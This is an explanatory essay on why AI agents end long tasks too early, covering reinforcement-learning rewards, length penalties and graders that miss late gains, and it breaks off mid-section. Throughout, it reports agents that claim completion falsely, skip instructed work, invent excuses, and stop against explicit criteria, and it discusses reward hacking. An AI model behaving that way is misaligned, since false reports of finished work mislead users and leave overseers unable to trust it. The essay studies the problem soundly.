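# Why AI models stop early on long tasks: rewards that miss small and hard-to-measure gains

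## How agents are trained on long tasks, and what early stopping looks like

Early stopping is the tendency of an AI agent to end its work on a task while more work would still be worth the cost to the person who asked for it. An agent is a language model with tools. It can run commands, open files, edit code or search the web, and it carries on step after step until it declares the job finished or something cuts it off. One such attempt, from the instruction to the end, is a run. Engineers call the software around the model the harness: it hands the model its tools, feeds the results back, and decides when a run may end. (Machine-learning engineers also use "early stopping" for halting a model's training before it memorises its data. That is a different subject.)

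Stopping early matters more on longer runs because users take longer to notice it, if they notice at all. Someone in a chat sees a half-finished answer and asks for the rest, but someone who leaves an agent working overnight won't find out until morning.

### From a score to a habit

Agents learn much of this work through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training then makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another model, or a person. Developers use many variants of reinforcement learning. The easiest to reason about is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *XRPO* (2025) describes as a dominant approach for tasks that a program can check.

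*VeriGate* (2026) sets out the steps. The model makes several runs at the same task, say eight. The grader gives each run 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each run then gets an "advantage", which measures how it did against its own group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the run's reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. If three of the eight runs pass, m is 0.375 and s is about 0.48, so each passing run gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing run about −0.77. Training then makes the steps of the passing runs more likely and those of the failing runs less likely, limiting how much each update can change the model, before moving to the next task.

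*VeriGate* points out that every step in a run gets the same credit. That includes the last step, where the model decided it was done, and the method doesn't score that decision separately. If the model fixes a bug but skips a check that the instructions asked for, and the run passes, training makes skipping the check more likely along with the fix.

The formula also teaches the model nothing when all eight runs get the same reward, even if every run was wrong, because none differs from the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes this problem, which is part of why short tasks are more efficient to train on. Pass-or-fail rewards carry so little information that the method needs many runs per task, according to *XRPO*. Eight runs take 80 minutes of agent time on a ten-minute task and 80 hours on a ten-hour task. The longer runs still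 produce only eight rewards, and those are more likely to all be zero.

Long runs can also fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can hold at once. When that happens, the harness must either end the run or replace the earlier text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), a safety and training document, says that training runs hit this limit more often as models become more capable. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has good reasons to train mostly on shorter tasks. Outsiders mostly have to guess what mix the large companies use.

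### Why training charges for length

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't depend on how long a run took. Developers who care about length can add a length penalty, which lowers the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word), step, minute or dollar the run uses.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that developers train models to get by without much computation "for obvious economic reasons". Another motive is to reduce padding. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, also quotes Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, who says that the people who graded answers tended to prefer longer ones, so models learned to treat length as a sign of quality. Developers then trained models to be more concise, and Singhal says that when this goes too far, models do less than the user asked without saying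 so.

An agent can also get stuck in a loop, rerunning the same failing command, and it scores zero whether it gives up after ten tries or a thousand. Unless the reward penalises the extra 990 tries, training doesn't favour giving up sooner. Developers want agents to have some willingness to quit, and a penalty is a simple way to train it.

A length penalty can have a stronger effect than its size suggests. If the model has mastered a task and all eight runs pass, the advantages are all zero without a penalty. With even a tiny penalty, the rewards differ only by length. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels out the penalty's size, so the shorter runs are reinforced as strongly as if the penalty were large. The only thing left for the model to learn from that task is to be brief. This is fine for a task like renaming a variable, but it may be a problem if the model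 also becomes brief on tasks where a shorter run gives the user a worse result.

Researchers call the general problem reward misspecification, a gap between what the reward scores and what the developer or user wants. On long tasks, this gap can arise in two ways. First, the grader may measure only part of the progress. If a user wants a reliable program and the grader runs forty tests, an hour spent fixing a bug that none of them would catch is valuable to the user but doesn't raise the reward. Second, the penalty for effort may be set wrong. A user who leaves an agent running all night may be glad to pay twenty dollars for a one per cent improvement, even though in training the penalty for that much work outweighed the reward for the same improvement. Both problems can occur even when the grader has no bugs and the model doesn't cheat.

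### What the behaviour looks like

In the Haiku 4.5 system card (October 2025), Anthropic defined agentic "laziness" as the tendency of models to "stop working on a problem prematurely, give incomplete answers, or cut corners". It did so while explaining why it had trained the model to track how much of its context window it had used. The definition is loose, since an agent can cut corners without stopping early. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a post for users of its coding agent Claude Code, describes the problem more narrowly, as Claude stopping before it has finished a complex task with many parts and declaring the job done. Its example is a security review in which Claude deals with 35 of 50 items.

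The most detailed account from a user comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. His 15 April post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Greenblatt, 2026) draws mainly on his work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. He found that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently failed to do everything it was told to do and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where success is hard to see at a glance. When Greenblatt asked for a small research project built around reproducing a published paper, and told the model that it was working autonomously and should be thorough, it often left out substantial parts and did not mention this in its report.

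The models gave odd reasons for stopping. When a second model reviewed the work and pointed out that something was missing, the first would call it future work or a documented limitation, or cite time constraints that did not exist. If Greenblatt set a budget, the model used it as an excuse to stop early. He eventually set up the harness so that the model could end a run only by printing a sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Sometimes it printed the sentence when that was untrue. Yet when he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not.

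Greenblatt has elsewhere described a starker case of early stopping. He gave models specific criteria for when to stop. They determined that the criteria were not met and stopped anyway, with an excuse that made no sense or plainly broke the instructions. This happened after they had made little progress for a while, and when he had them continue, they made further progress. That progress matters because a model that would gain nothing by continuing is right to stop, whatever reason it gives.

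The problem was milder in Opus 4.6, which less often left tasks egregiously incomplete. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window of 1 million tokens, up from 200,000. The problem still tended to appear around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens in. He says his usage is unusual because he gives the model hard tasks that are often difficult to check, in a harness that runs for a long time with nobody watching. He expects much less of this behaviour in ordinary coding with a person closely involved. His account is one experienced user's impression, mostly without counts, so it is probably good evidence that the behaviour exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

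One much-repeated case comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He told Fortune that a user had given Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Russell was describing somebody else's session second-hand, and Nolan's account of what he said doesn't include the user's name, the model version or a log.

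*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the anecdote with a benchmark built around the same situation. The researchers asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or text in five scenarios, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and agents that overclaimed missed them at nearly double the rate of agents that had opened every file.

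### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Some of what people call laziness is something else, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the work the score is meant to measure, such as by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, at first took the behaviour for reward hacking and then changed the label. The agents that Fu trained and evaluated did not tamper with the tests or hard-code the expected answers. They wrote a couple of easy tests of their own, passed them, and declared the task done. Bengio uses the term more broadly, and told Nolan that the "laziness" is a kind of reward hacking in which models take the path of least resistance. Fu's narrower usage seems better, because closing a loophole stops a hack, but a model that stops early because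 stopping was rewarded in training will keep doing so even under a grader with no loopholes. The distinction is less clear when the grader is a model that reads the agent's summary, since a false "all done" can then earn reward that the work did not.

Inability is harder to rule out as a cause of early stopping, and it can easily look like a choice to stop. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents act as advocates for patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Almost all of the agents that finished early had done some work. But according to the paper, the main reason agents did not complete the task was that they did not find the route to the result. An agent that cannot see what to try next will also stop early, and a larger reward for persistence might only make it wander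 for longer.

A model can also misjudge how much work is left. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial scores from 0 to 1 for long command-line tasks. It calls a run a "false finish" if the agent ends it at a fairly high score without having satisfied the hidden checks. On one task, seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with roughly 20 minutes left. They may well have misjudged the task as complete. That explanation is less plausible for Kimi K2.6, whose early exits came at an average score of 0.11.

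Stopping is sometimes the right choice. *Termination Lag* (2026) examines the opposite of early stopping, in which coding agents keep working after their patch is already correct. It cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that later edits can destroy a correct fix, so more work can do harm even when computation is free. Whether a given stop was early therefore depends on what the next hour would have brought and how much the user would have valued it, and two users can reasonably disagree about the same run.

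The harness can also turn a pause into a stop. ITHome's *Opus 5.5 干一半就开溜？*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5.5, explains that the model often sends progress reports during long jobs. Some of these end the model's turn without calling a tool, and many older harnesses treat any such turn as the end of the job. Something similar may have happened in a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), where the model qwen3.7-max ended a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had a hypothesis but had run no experiment, and its last message said it was ready for the next instruction. A harness that replied "go on" might have got the rest of the work. But the model was supposed to work through the task's several stages on its own, so from the task-setter's point of view it still stopped early.

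None of these descriptions fits the runs that Greenblatt found strangest. In those runs, the model had been told to continue, had checked that it wasn't finished, and made further progress once he had it carry on. He suspects that the length penalty, among other things, causes this early stopping. Others point to graders that miss the later gains, or to causes that have little to do with the reward.

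## The view that the penalty for length is too high for long tasks

Greenblatt suspects that, because of the length penalty, training rewarded models for stopping early, and that they developed a drive to stop that is strong enough in practice to override an instruction to keep going.

The argument depends on developers training on different tasks from the ones Greenblatt sets. He thinks developers have more reason to train on shorter tasks, whereas he wants his agents to continue for a long time even when the gains are small. On tasks like his, the extra progress is often hard to measure, but the penalty for the extra length applies in full. So a run that stopped earlier than he wants would probably have scored higher in training.

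Bengio's remark to Nolan about economic reasons supports the first half of this, that developers train models to save computation. He called it an example of implicit goals that end up contradicting other goals and the user's instructions. Greenblatt thinks something similar happened, though Bengio was speaking about AI models in general and gave no details of any company's training.

The behaviour also looks like what a length penalty would produce. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that after some point the models seemed desperate to exit and did any further tasks as minimally as they could. He thought this was consistent with a habit learned in reinforcement learning that gave some reward for finishing earlier, and he names a length penalty as one possible cause. He is guessing, because he could not observe the training. He also mostly blames the wider pattern of models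 overselling poor work on how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

Pressure to be brief seems to have made an agent lazier in at least one public case. Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded in April 2026 that the tool had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest actions over the best ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Nolan does not describe that attempt as a reward in training, so the case is only weak evidence about length penalties.

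### The stopping rule

A little calculus shows why a penalty that works well on short tasks can do badly on long ones. Let t be the hours a run has lasted, m(t) the measured progress at that time on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ the penalty per hour. The reward for stopping at time t is

R(t) = m(t) − λt

A few more minutes of work add to m(t) and also add to the penalty. As long as progress is coming in faster than λ per hour, continuing raises the reward. Once it comes in more slowly than that, continuing lowers it. If progress keeps slowing down as the run goes on, the best run therefore stops where

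m′(t) = λ

Here m′(t) is the slope of the progress curve, or the marginal gain from one more hour. A firm follows the same rule when it stops hiring once the next worker would bring in less than the wage. The rule doesn't depend on how much of the task is left, so an agent can be a fifth of the way through and already be past the point where the reward favours continuing.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, derive the same condition for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They assume that accuracy rises with the length L of that reasoning up to some point L* and is roughly flat after it. The reward is accuracy minus a penalty λL, where λ is fixed, so it is highest where the slope of the accuracy curve equals λ. Because the curve is roughly flat from L* onwards, any penalty above zero makes the reward peak before L*. The model therefore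 stops reasoning when more reasoning would still have raised its accuracy, which Liu and colleagues call premature compression.

This result is derived rather than measured, and "premature" is a strong word for it. If λ is tiny, the model loses only a tiny amount of accuracy and saves tokens that may have been worth more than that accuracy. The result matters only when λ is larger than it should be.

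Liu and colleagues also describe the accuracy curve as S-shaped, meaning it rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The slope of such a curve can equal λ at two points, and the reward is lowest at the earlier one. Many long tasks probably have this shape. An agent may spend its first hour reading code and setting up tools before anything improves, and its reward falls during that hour. If the penalty is high enough, the later gains never make up for the slow start, so a run that does almost nothing gets the highest reward.

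### An illustration with a short task and a long one

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not describe any real model. Suppose measured progress follows the curve

m(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ (the Greek letter tau) is a number of hours that sets how slow the task is. After τ hours the agent has done about 63% of the task, and each further τ hours completes 63% of whatever remains. The slope of this curve is e^(−t/τ)/τ. Setting the slope equal to λ gives the time at which the best run stops and the share of the task it has completed by then:

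t = τ ln(1/(λτ)) and m = 1 − λτ

Suppose the penalty in training is 0.2 an hour. On a short task with τ = 0.25 hours, the run with the highest reward stops after 0.75 hours with 95% of the task done, and few users would complain. On a long task with τ = 4 hours, progress starts at 0.25 an hour, just above the penalty. It slows to 0.2 an hour after about 0.9 hours, so the best run stops there with 20% done. At τ = 5 hours, progress is never faster than the penalty, so the model gets the highest reward by not starting.

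Now take a user with the same long task who loses 0.01 for each hour it takes. This user wants the agent to continue until the task is 96% done, which takes about 12.9 hours.

| Task (τ, in hours) | Stop at a penalty of 0.2 an hour | Stop at a cost of 0.01 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% done after 0.75 hours | 99.75% done after 1.5 hours |
| 1 | 80% done after 1.6 hours | 99% done after 4.6 hours |
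| 4 | 20% done after 0.9 hours | 96% done after 12.9 hours |
| 5 | does not begin | 95% done after 15 hours |

With the higher penalty, the agent works for less time on the four-hour task than on the one-hour task. As tasks get slower, its working time rises to a maximum of about 1.8 hours and then falls.

The user also loses much more from the early stop on the long task (about 0.64) than on the short one (about 0.04), counting each hour as a loss of 0.01 to them. A developer who tested the penalty mainly on short tasks would see almost nothing wrong with it.

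One reason the user's cost could be so much lower than the training penalty is that the reward runs from 0 to 1 on every task, however valuable the task is. If an hour of the agent's work costs five dollars, that is 0.2 of the value of a 25-dollar job but only 0.01 of the value of a 500-dollar job. A penalty of 0.2 per hour is then right for the first job and twenty times too high for the second. This is probably the most persuasive form of the argument, because it holds even if whoever set the penalty chose well for the tasks they had in mind.

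The result depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the task is to review 50 similar files. Each file takes about as long as the last and adds the same 2%, so the slope stays constant until the work is finished. Every file is then equally worth reviewing, and a constant penalty would lead the model to review all of them or none. Yet in Anthropic's example of a security review, Claude dealt with 35 items out of 50. Explaining a stop partway down such a list requires an additional cause, such as a grader that gives less credit for later items or a habit the model learned on other kinds of tasks.

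### What developers charge in practice

Real penalties are often not constant. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a coding agent by the company behind the Cursor code editor. It combines several costs into one number x: the tokens the model uses for thinking, for calling tools and for its final message, the tokens that the tools return, and the numbers of tool calls and turns. The penalty is then

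C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set how sharply the curve bends. The price of the next unit of work is the slope of this curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), which starts at 1 and falls as the run gets longer. If k were 1 and q were 0.5, the price at x = 99 would be a tenth of the price at the start. Cursor chose this shape because people mind extra effort more on an easy task that needs a few tool calls than on a long one that may need hundreds. The company also penalises the model for writing items on a to-do list and leaving them unfinished, which is a direct charge on one kind of early stopping.

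*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, uses a different formula with a similar effect. A successful run gets the full reward of 1 if it uses no more than N tokens. Beyond that, a successful run of n tokens gets 1 − α ln(n/N), where α sets the strength of the penalty. Each doubling in length lowers the reward by the same amount, so going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 lowers it as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Failed runs get zero whatever their length.

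That last detail matters more than it may seem to. When only successful runs pay for their length, a model that is unlikely to succeed has little to lose by carrying on. Let p(t) be the chance that a run has succeeded by time t, and suppose that successful runs pay λ per hour. The average reward is p(t)(1 − λt), and it stops rising where

p′(t)(1 − λt) = λp(t)

Suppose that only successful runs are penalized, at 0.2 per hour, and that after one hour the chance of success is 10%. Continuing raises the expected reward if the chance of success grows by more than 2.5 percentage points per hour. If failed runs were penalized too, it would have to grow by more than 20 points per hour. Penalizing only successful runs therefore gives a model little reason to quit when its chance of success is low. The penalty discourages further work most when the model is already fairly sure of passing, and the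 grader might not have detected the benefit of that work anyway.

When every run in a group passes, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect, but developers have also found ways to avoid this. Cursor does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards. *FrogNano* discards any group whose runs all got the same result before the penalty, so length counts only on tasks where some runs passed and others failed.

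These two cases support Greenblatt's explanation by confirming that developers of coding agents penalize length, which outsiders otherwise have to infer. They also weaken it, because they show developers lowering the penalty for long runs, as someone who shared his worry would want. A lower penalty can still be too high for a task that warrants thirteen hours of work, but the simple case of a constant λ probably overstates the problem for these two agents. Greenblatt's observations come from Anthropic's models, and neither document describes how Anthropic trains them.

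### When progress stalls

The stopping rule assumes that progress slows down smoothly. But in research and debugging, an agent often tries several ideas that fail, and the score stays flat for an hour or two before one works. During that time the slope is zero, which is below any penalty, so a rule based only on recent progress would have the agent stop immediately.

Whether the agent should stop depends on what further work is likely to achieve. Suppose two more hours of work have a 30% chance of producing a gain of 0.2, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the penalty is 0.02 an hour, the total penalty for those hours is 0.04, so the agent should continue. If the penalty is 0.05 an hour, the total is 0.10, so it should stop. The break-even penalty is 0.03 an hour. The agent has made no recent progress in either case, so it can't decide whether to stop from recent progress alone.

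A breakthrough may also make further gains possible. At a penalty of 0.05 an hour, continuing becomes worthwhile if those gains would be worth more than about 0.13 after subtracting their own time penalty, because 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.13) is about 0.10. Such gains are often the main reason to persist with a research project. An agent that values only the next visible improvement will give up too soon even if its penalty is right.

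Plateaus are also hard to learn from. With a penalty of 0.02 an hour, persisting is worthwhile on average. Every run that continues loses 0.04 to the penalty, and only three in ten get the gain of 0.2, so the average net benefit is 0.02. But the results of individual runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a developer would need roughly 80 such runs for the average benefit to stand out from the noise by two standard errors. Training does push in the right direction on average, but long runs are expensive, and a developer may never make enough of them for the benefit to show.

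A high length penalty might explain Greenblatt's strangest cases, in which the model stopped after a stretch of little progress. Stopping could have maximized its reward even though he wanted it to continue. Or the penalty could have been reasonable, and the model could have learned to treat any such stretch as the end of the task. His observations don't distinguish between these explanations or show how often continuing would have produced no further progress.

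### How a habit from short tasks could carry over

A model doesn't have access to the progress curve or λ while it works, so it probably learns cues in training for when to finish. On a short coding task, a sensible cue might be that the main tests pass and the last few edits changed little, and stopping there loses almost nothing. On a task that is worth thirteen hours of work, the same cue may appear in the second hour, when the agent has a rough version working and the remaining gains come slowly.

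A length penalty that is too high can explain early stopping only if a model's effort is partly habit, and not just a response to the task. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives some support for this, finding that reasoning models seemed to use a large, fixed budget of exploration regardless of a problem's difficulty. Phi-4-reasoning used about 6,066 tokens per answer and got 72% right, while Phi-4 used about 379 tokens and got 79% right. These models are more than a year old, and their mistake was doing too much work on easy problems. But a model that doesn't adjust its effort for easy sums may also fail to adjust it for projects that need a lot of work.

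A length limit that seems high enough for the training tasks can also be too low for other tasks. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on mathematics with different caps on the length of their reasoning. On problems like those in training, accuracy showed no clear improvement once the cap was above 256 tokens. On an unfamiliar kind of problem, which asked for the value of an expression mixing several arithmetic operations, accuracy kept rising with larger caps. This happened even when every model had the same 4,096 tokens at test time, so the difference came mainly from the cap in training. A developer who looked only at the familiar problems would have chosen a cap that was too low for the unfamiliar ones. The comparison with agents is loose, because the experiment used a cap rather than a penalty and tested single answers to maths problems.

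In a closer case, Luc Feron and a co-author trained a small model with a length penalty on maths alone and found that it then took more shortcuts when counting spelling mistakes (*side effects of length penalty in rl*). So a length penalty on one kind of task can affect how a model does another, at least in small models.

None of this yet explains why a model would stop when the user has told it not to. Greenblatt has noticed the opposite problem, in which a model does more work than it was told to. If he gives Opus 4.6 a hard maths problem and very clearly tells it to answer at once without reasoning, it often reasons anyway, though it obeys on easy problems. He presumes that in training, a right answer in the wrong format scored better than a wrong answer that followed the instructions. Early stopping could arise in the same way. If runs that ignored "don't stop until every criterion is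 met" were shorter and usually scored as well as runs that obeyed, training would favour ignoring it.

Training might instead have taught a model the more general lesson, to stop when further work isn't worth its cost. Such a model would work for longer when a user says that cost hardly matters. Greenblatt's explanation requires training to have produced a cruder habit of stopping early. It also suggests that the habit should vary with the setting. He expects models to lean towards carrying on in settings like those where the gains from extra work outweighed the length penalty during training. But he adds that context-dependent drives may be the wrong way to think about this, and that training may carry over in some very different way.

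### When a length penalty does no harm

One objection is that a length penalty only makes the model account for a real downside of taking longer. Someone waiting for a small fix doesn't want the agent to spend another hour on the last 5%. Without a penalty, the agent in the illustration would never have a reason to stop, because it could always make a little more progress. If the penalty matches the user's trade-off between time and progress, the model stops when the user would want it to.

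Greenblatt grants that length penalties wouldn't be an issue if they matched the trade-offs he wants, which means encouraging roughly the behaviour he asks for when a model is given instructions like his. This condition is demanding because the penalty would have to change with the instructions.

A single penalty can't meet it, and a compromise doesn't help much. In the earlier task with τ = 4 hours, an impatient user might lose 0.2 for each hour of waiting, and a patient one 0.01. A compromise penalty of 0.05 would have the agent work for about 6.4 hours and finish 80% of the task. The patient user would lose about 0.1 compared with the ideal stopping point. The impatient user would get 0.8 of the task but lose about 1.3 to waiting, and would have been better off never asking. A developer whose users are mostly impatient might reasonably set the penalty high and accept that a few people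 with overnight jobs will get poor service.

The objection is right that length penalties are not a problem in themselves, but a penalty that stays the same whatever the user asks for still is. Developers can vary the penalty with the difficulty of the task, which would help, but it would not account for two people who want different amounts of work on the same task. For that, the model has to learn to tell from the instructions how much an extra hour of work is worth. In his strangest cases, Greenblatt had told the model exactly when to stop, so a lack of instructions can't explain why it stopped early. If a length penalty caused those stops, it did not adjust to the user's instructions.

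A length penalty gives a model a reason to stop with 20% of the work done, but not to report that the work is complete, because an honest report would take about as many tokens as a false one. A false report earns more reward than an honest one only if the grader misses what the model left out. Such a grader can also cause early stopping. If it counts only half of every gain, the best stopping point is the same as with an accurate grader and twice the penalty. The stopping point alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the penalty was too high or the grader missed part of the progress.

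## The view that graders cannot see the further gains

A model can stop too early if the grader misses the later gains, even when the length penalty is exactly what the user would have chosen. The grader can miss a gain because it doesn't change the run from a fail to a pass, because the grader doesn't check for it, or because it is smaller than the error in the score.

### Progress on either side of a pass mark

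Many graders reduce a long piece of work to a pass or a fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives an idea of how much progress this can hide, because it gives partial scores for tasks that most models fail. It has 46 tasks, such as reproducing the experiments in a paper, repairing a broken data pipeline or playing a long game. The researchers split each task into subtasks, and a program checks them when the run ends. Subtask k gets a score r_k between 0 and 1, and the score for the whole run is a weighted average:

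R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of subtask k. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight when the task needs it. Some subtasks are all-or-nothing, while others give more credit the closer the result comes to a target. A run passes if R is at least 0.95.

The researchers ran 17 models on every task, for a total of 782 runs. Only 50 passed, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 runs, or 62.8%, made real progress, but pass/fail grading would have scored them the same as runs that achieved nothing. Ninety of them were near-misses, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, almost twice the number of passes. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five near-misses, the best at 0.94.

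In training, a pass/fail reward would give a model nothing for improving a run from 0.3 to 0.9. If all eight runs in a group fell in that range, their advantages would all be zero. If a length penalty also applied to failed runs, the shortest one would get the highest reward. But the benchmark tests finished models, so we can't tell from it how many developers train on long tasks with a pass mark.

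Of the 660 unsuccessful runs on this benchmark, 518 ran out of time while the agent was still working, and 124 ended because the agent chose to stop. Only 14 of those 124 had scored 0.75 or more. Most models averaged between 0.22 and 0.39 when they stopped early, and the highest average was 0.51, for Kimi K2.7 Code. The researchers think early exits often come from overconfidence and weak self-checking, which fits the near-misses well. An agent that stops at 0.3 may instead have concluded that it would not pass, in which case a pass/fail reward gives it no reason to improve the work further.

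All-or-nothing grading can make a model work longer than partial credit would, as long as the model has a good chance of passing. On the earlier progress curve with τ = 4 hours, a pass mark set at 95% of the task takes about 12 hours to reach. At a penalty of 0.05 an hour, the penalty totals 0.6, less than the reward of 1 for passing, so the model does best by working all the way to 95%. With partial credit and the same hourly penalty, it would do best to stop after 6.4 hours, at 80%. At a penalty of 0.2 an hour, reaching the pass mark would bring a total penalty of 2.4, more than the reward, so the model would do best by not starting.

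Once a run has done enough to pass, training can discourage further work. Suppose seven runs out of eight pass. Six finish quickly and get 0.95 after the length penalty. The seventh takes longer because it also fixes a bug that no test covers, and it gets 0.70. The failed run gets 0. The group's average is 0.80, so the most careful run has an advantage of about −0.32 standard deviations, and training makes its steps less likely. Without the penalty, its advantage would have been about +0.38.

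*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this problem in groups where nearly every answer is correct, such as 15 out of 16. In these groups, correct answers of above-average length can end up with negative advantages. In a worked example from *DRPO* (2025), adding a length penalty lowers one correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. Both papers treat this as a flaw in the method and propose ways around it, so a careful developer may well avoid it.

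### Work that the grader doesn't check

Partial credit doesn't help with progress that no part of the grader measures. Suppose the grader registers a share q of every gain. Measured progress is then q(1 − e^(−t/τ)), and setting its slope equal to the penalty λ, as the stopping rule requires, gives the share of the task that the best run completes:

1 − λτ/q

On a task with τ = 2 hours and a penalty of 0.2 an hour, a grader that registers every gain in full leads the model to stop after 1.8 hours with 60% done. If the grader registers only half of each gain, the model gets the highest reward by stopping after about 27 minutes with 20% done. If it registers 40% or less, the model gets the highest reward by not starting. On a short task with τ = 0.25 hours, registering only half of each gain lowers the completed share just from 95% to 90%.

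In the formula, the grader undercounts early and late gains equally. More often, it probably misses only the late ones. A program's tests, for example, cover its main features, but much of the later work goes into rare inputs, readable code and documentation. Suppose the grader registers everything up to 80% of the task and nothing after that. The reward then peaks no later than 80%, however small the penalty is, because each further minute adds to the penalty without raising the score. With no penalty, the reward is flat after 80%, and training favours neither stopping nor continuing.

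A lower length penalty can make up for a grader that undercounts all gains equally. But if the grader gives no credit for the last fifth of the work, no penalty above zero will get the model to do it.

There is good evidence that automatic graders miss part of the work. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't easy to use as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Today's agents are much better, but an agent of any ability can neglect these things and still pass tests that don't check them.

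The tests can also miss plain errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. In one study, an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Because the attacker was deliberately searching for gaps in the tests, this figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would pass with unfinished work by accident.

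Another of the surveyed studies is less worrying, because the gaps in its tests seem to have done little harm. Researchers trained a model on short Python problems whose tests accepted some wrong answers. This made the training reward too high but did not affect the model's accuracy on separate problems, and the wrongly accepted answers did not become more common over 800 training steps. However, once the tests pass on a problem that takes a few lines of code, there isn't much left to do, so the result may not carry over to a task that takes all day.

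### Errors in the score

Graders also make random errors, which matter more for small gains than for large ones. Suppose each run's score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two runs' errors then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. A run that is truly better by 0.2 gets the higher score about 92% of the time, but a run that is better by 0.02 gets it only about 56% of the time. A program, however, can count length exactly. On this argument, training penalizes the extra length of carrying on much more reliably than it rewards the small gains.

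That comparison is a little misleading, because the score and the penalty go into the same reward. An error big enough to hide a gain of 0.02 will also hide a penalty of 0.02. If the errors are too high as often as they are too low, they leave the average reward unchanged. The best stopping point then stays where it was, but the developer needs more runs to find it. A gain of 0.02 takes about 200 pairs of runs to stand out by two standard errors, while a gain of 0.2 takes two pairs.

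Grading noise can still favour brevity when a developer trains on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks that every run clearly passes give a clean signal to be brief, while the signal to persist comes from hard tasks and is mixed with grading errors. Discarding groups in which every run passes, as *FrogNano* does, reduces this imbalance.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, raise a more general objection to blaming noise. They describe a pass/fail grader by J, the chance that it passes good work minus the chance that it passes bad work. A grader that passes 80% of good runs and 10% of bad ones has J = 0.7. In their mathematical model of GRPO, good runs eventually replace bad ones whenever J is above zero, and grading errors only slow this down. When they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial grading errors, its accuracy rose when J was above zero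 and fell when J was below zero, as they had predicted.

But their model has no length penalty, and adding one changes the result. If an extra hour raises the true chance of success by ten percentage points, it raises the chance of passing a grader with J = 0.7 by only seven, while the penalty for that hour stays the same. J therefore has the same effect as q in the formula above. If the curve in the example with τ = 2 hours is read as the chance of success, a grader with J = 0.7 lowers the best stopping point from 60% to about 43%. More training won't correct this, because the model is already doing what earns the most reward.

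Random errors can also do lasting harm without a length penalty, because developers train for a limited time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these errors mostly slow learning but can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, models trained with J = 0.3 finished with scores of 14.6 to 16.0, depending on the kind of error, compared with 20.8 when the grader made no errors.

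The more serious grader errors in the survey are those that a model can learn to trigger. In one case, a language model grader tended to approve answers with certain stock openings, and after training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were only "Thought Process:". A grader that tends to accept confident summaries could reward false claims of completion in a similar way, which would help explain why models that stop early also say they have finished. This is still a conjecture for long tasks, since Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders for such tasks but no studies of training with them.

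### The economics of paying for measured work

Economists made a similar argument about people decades ago. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

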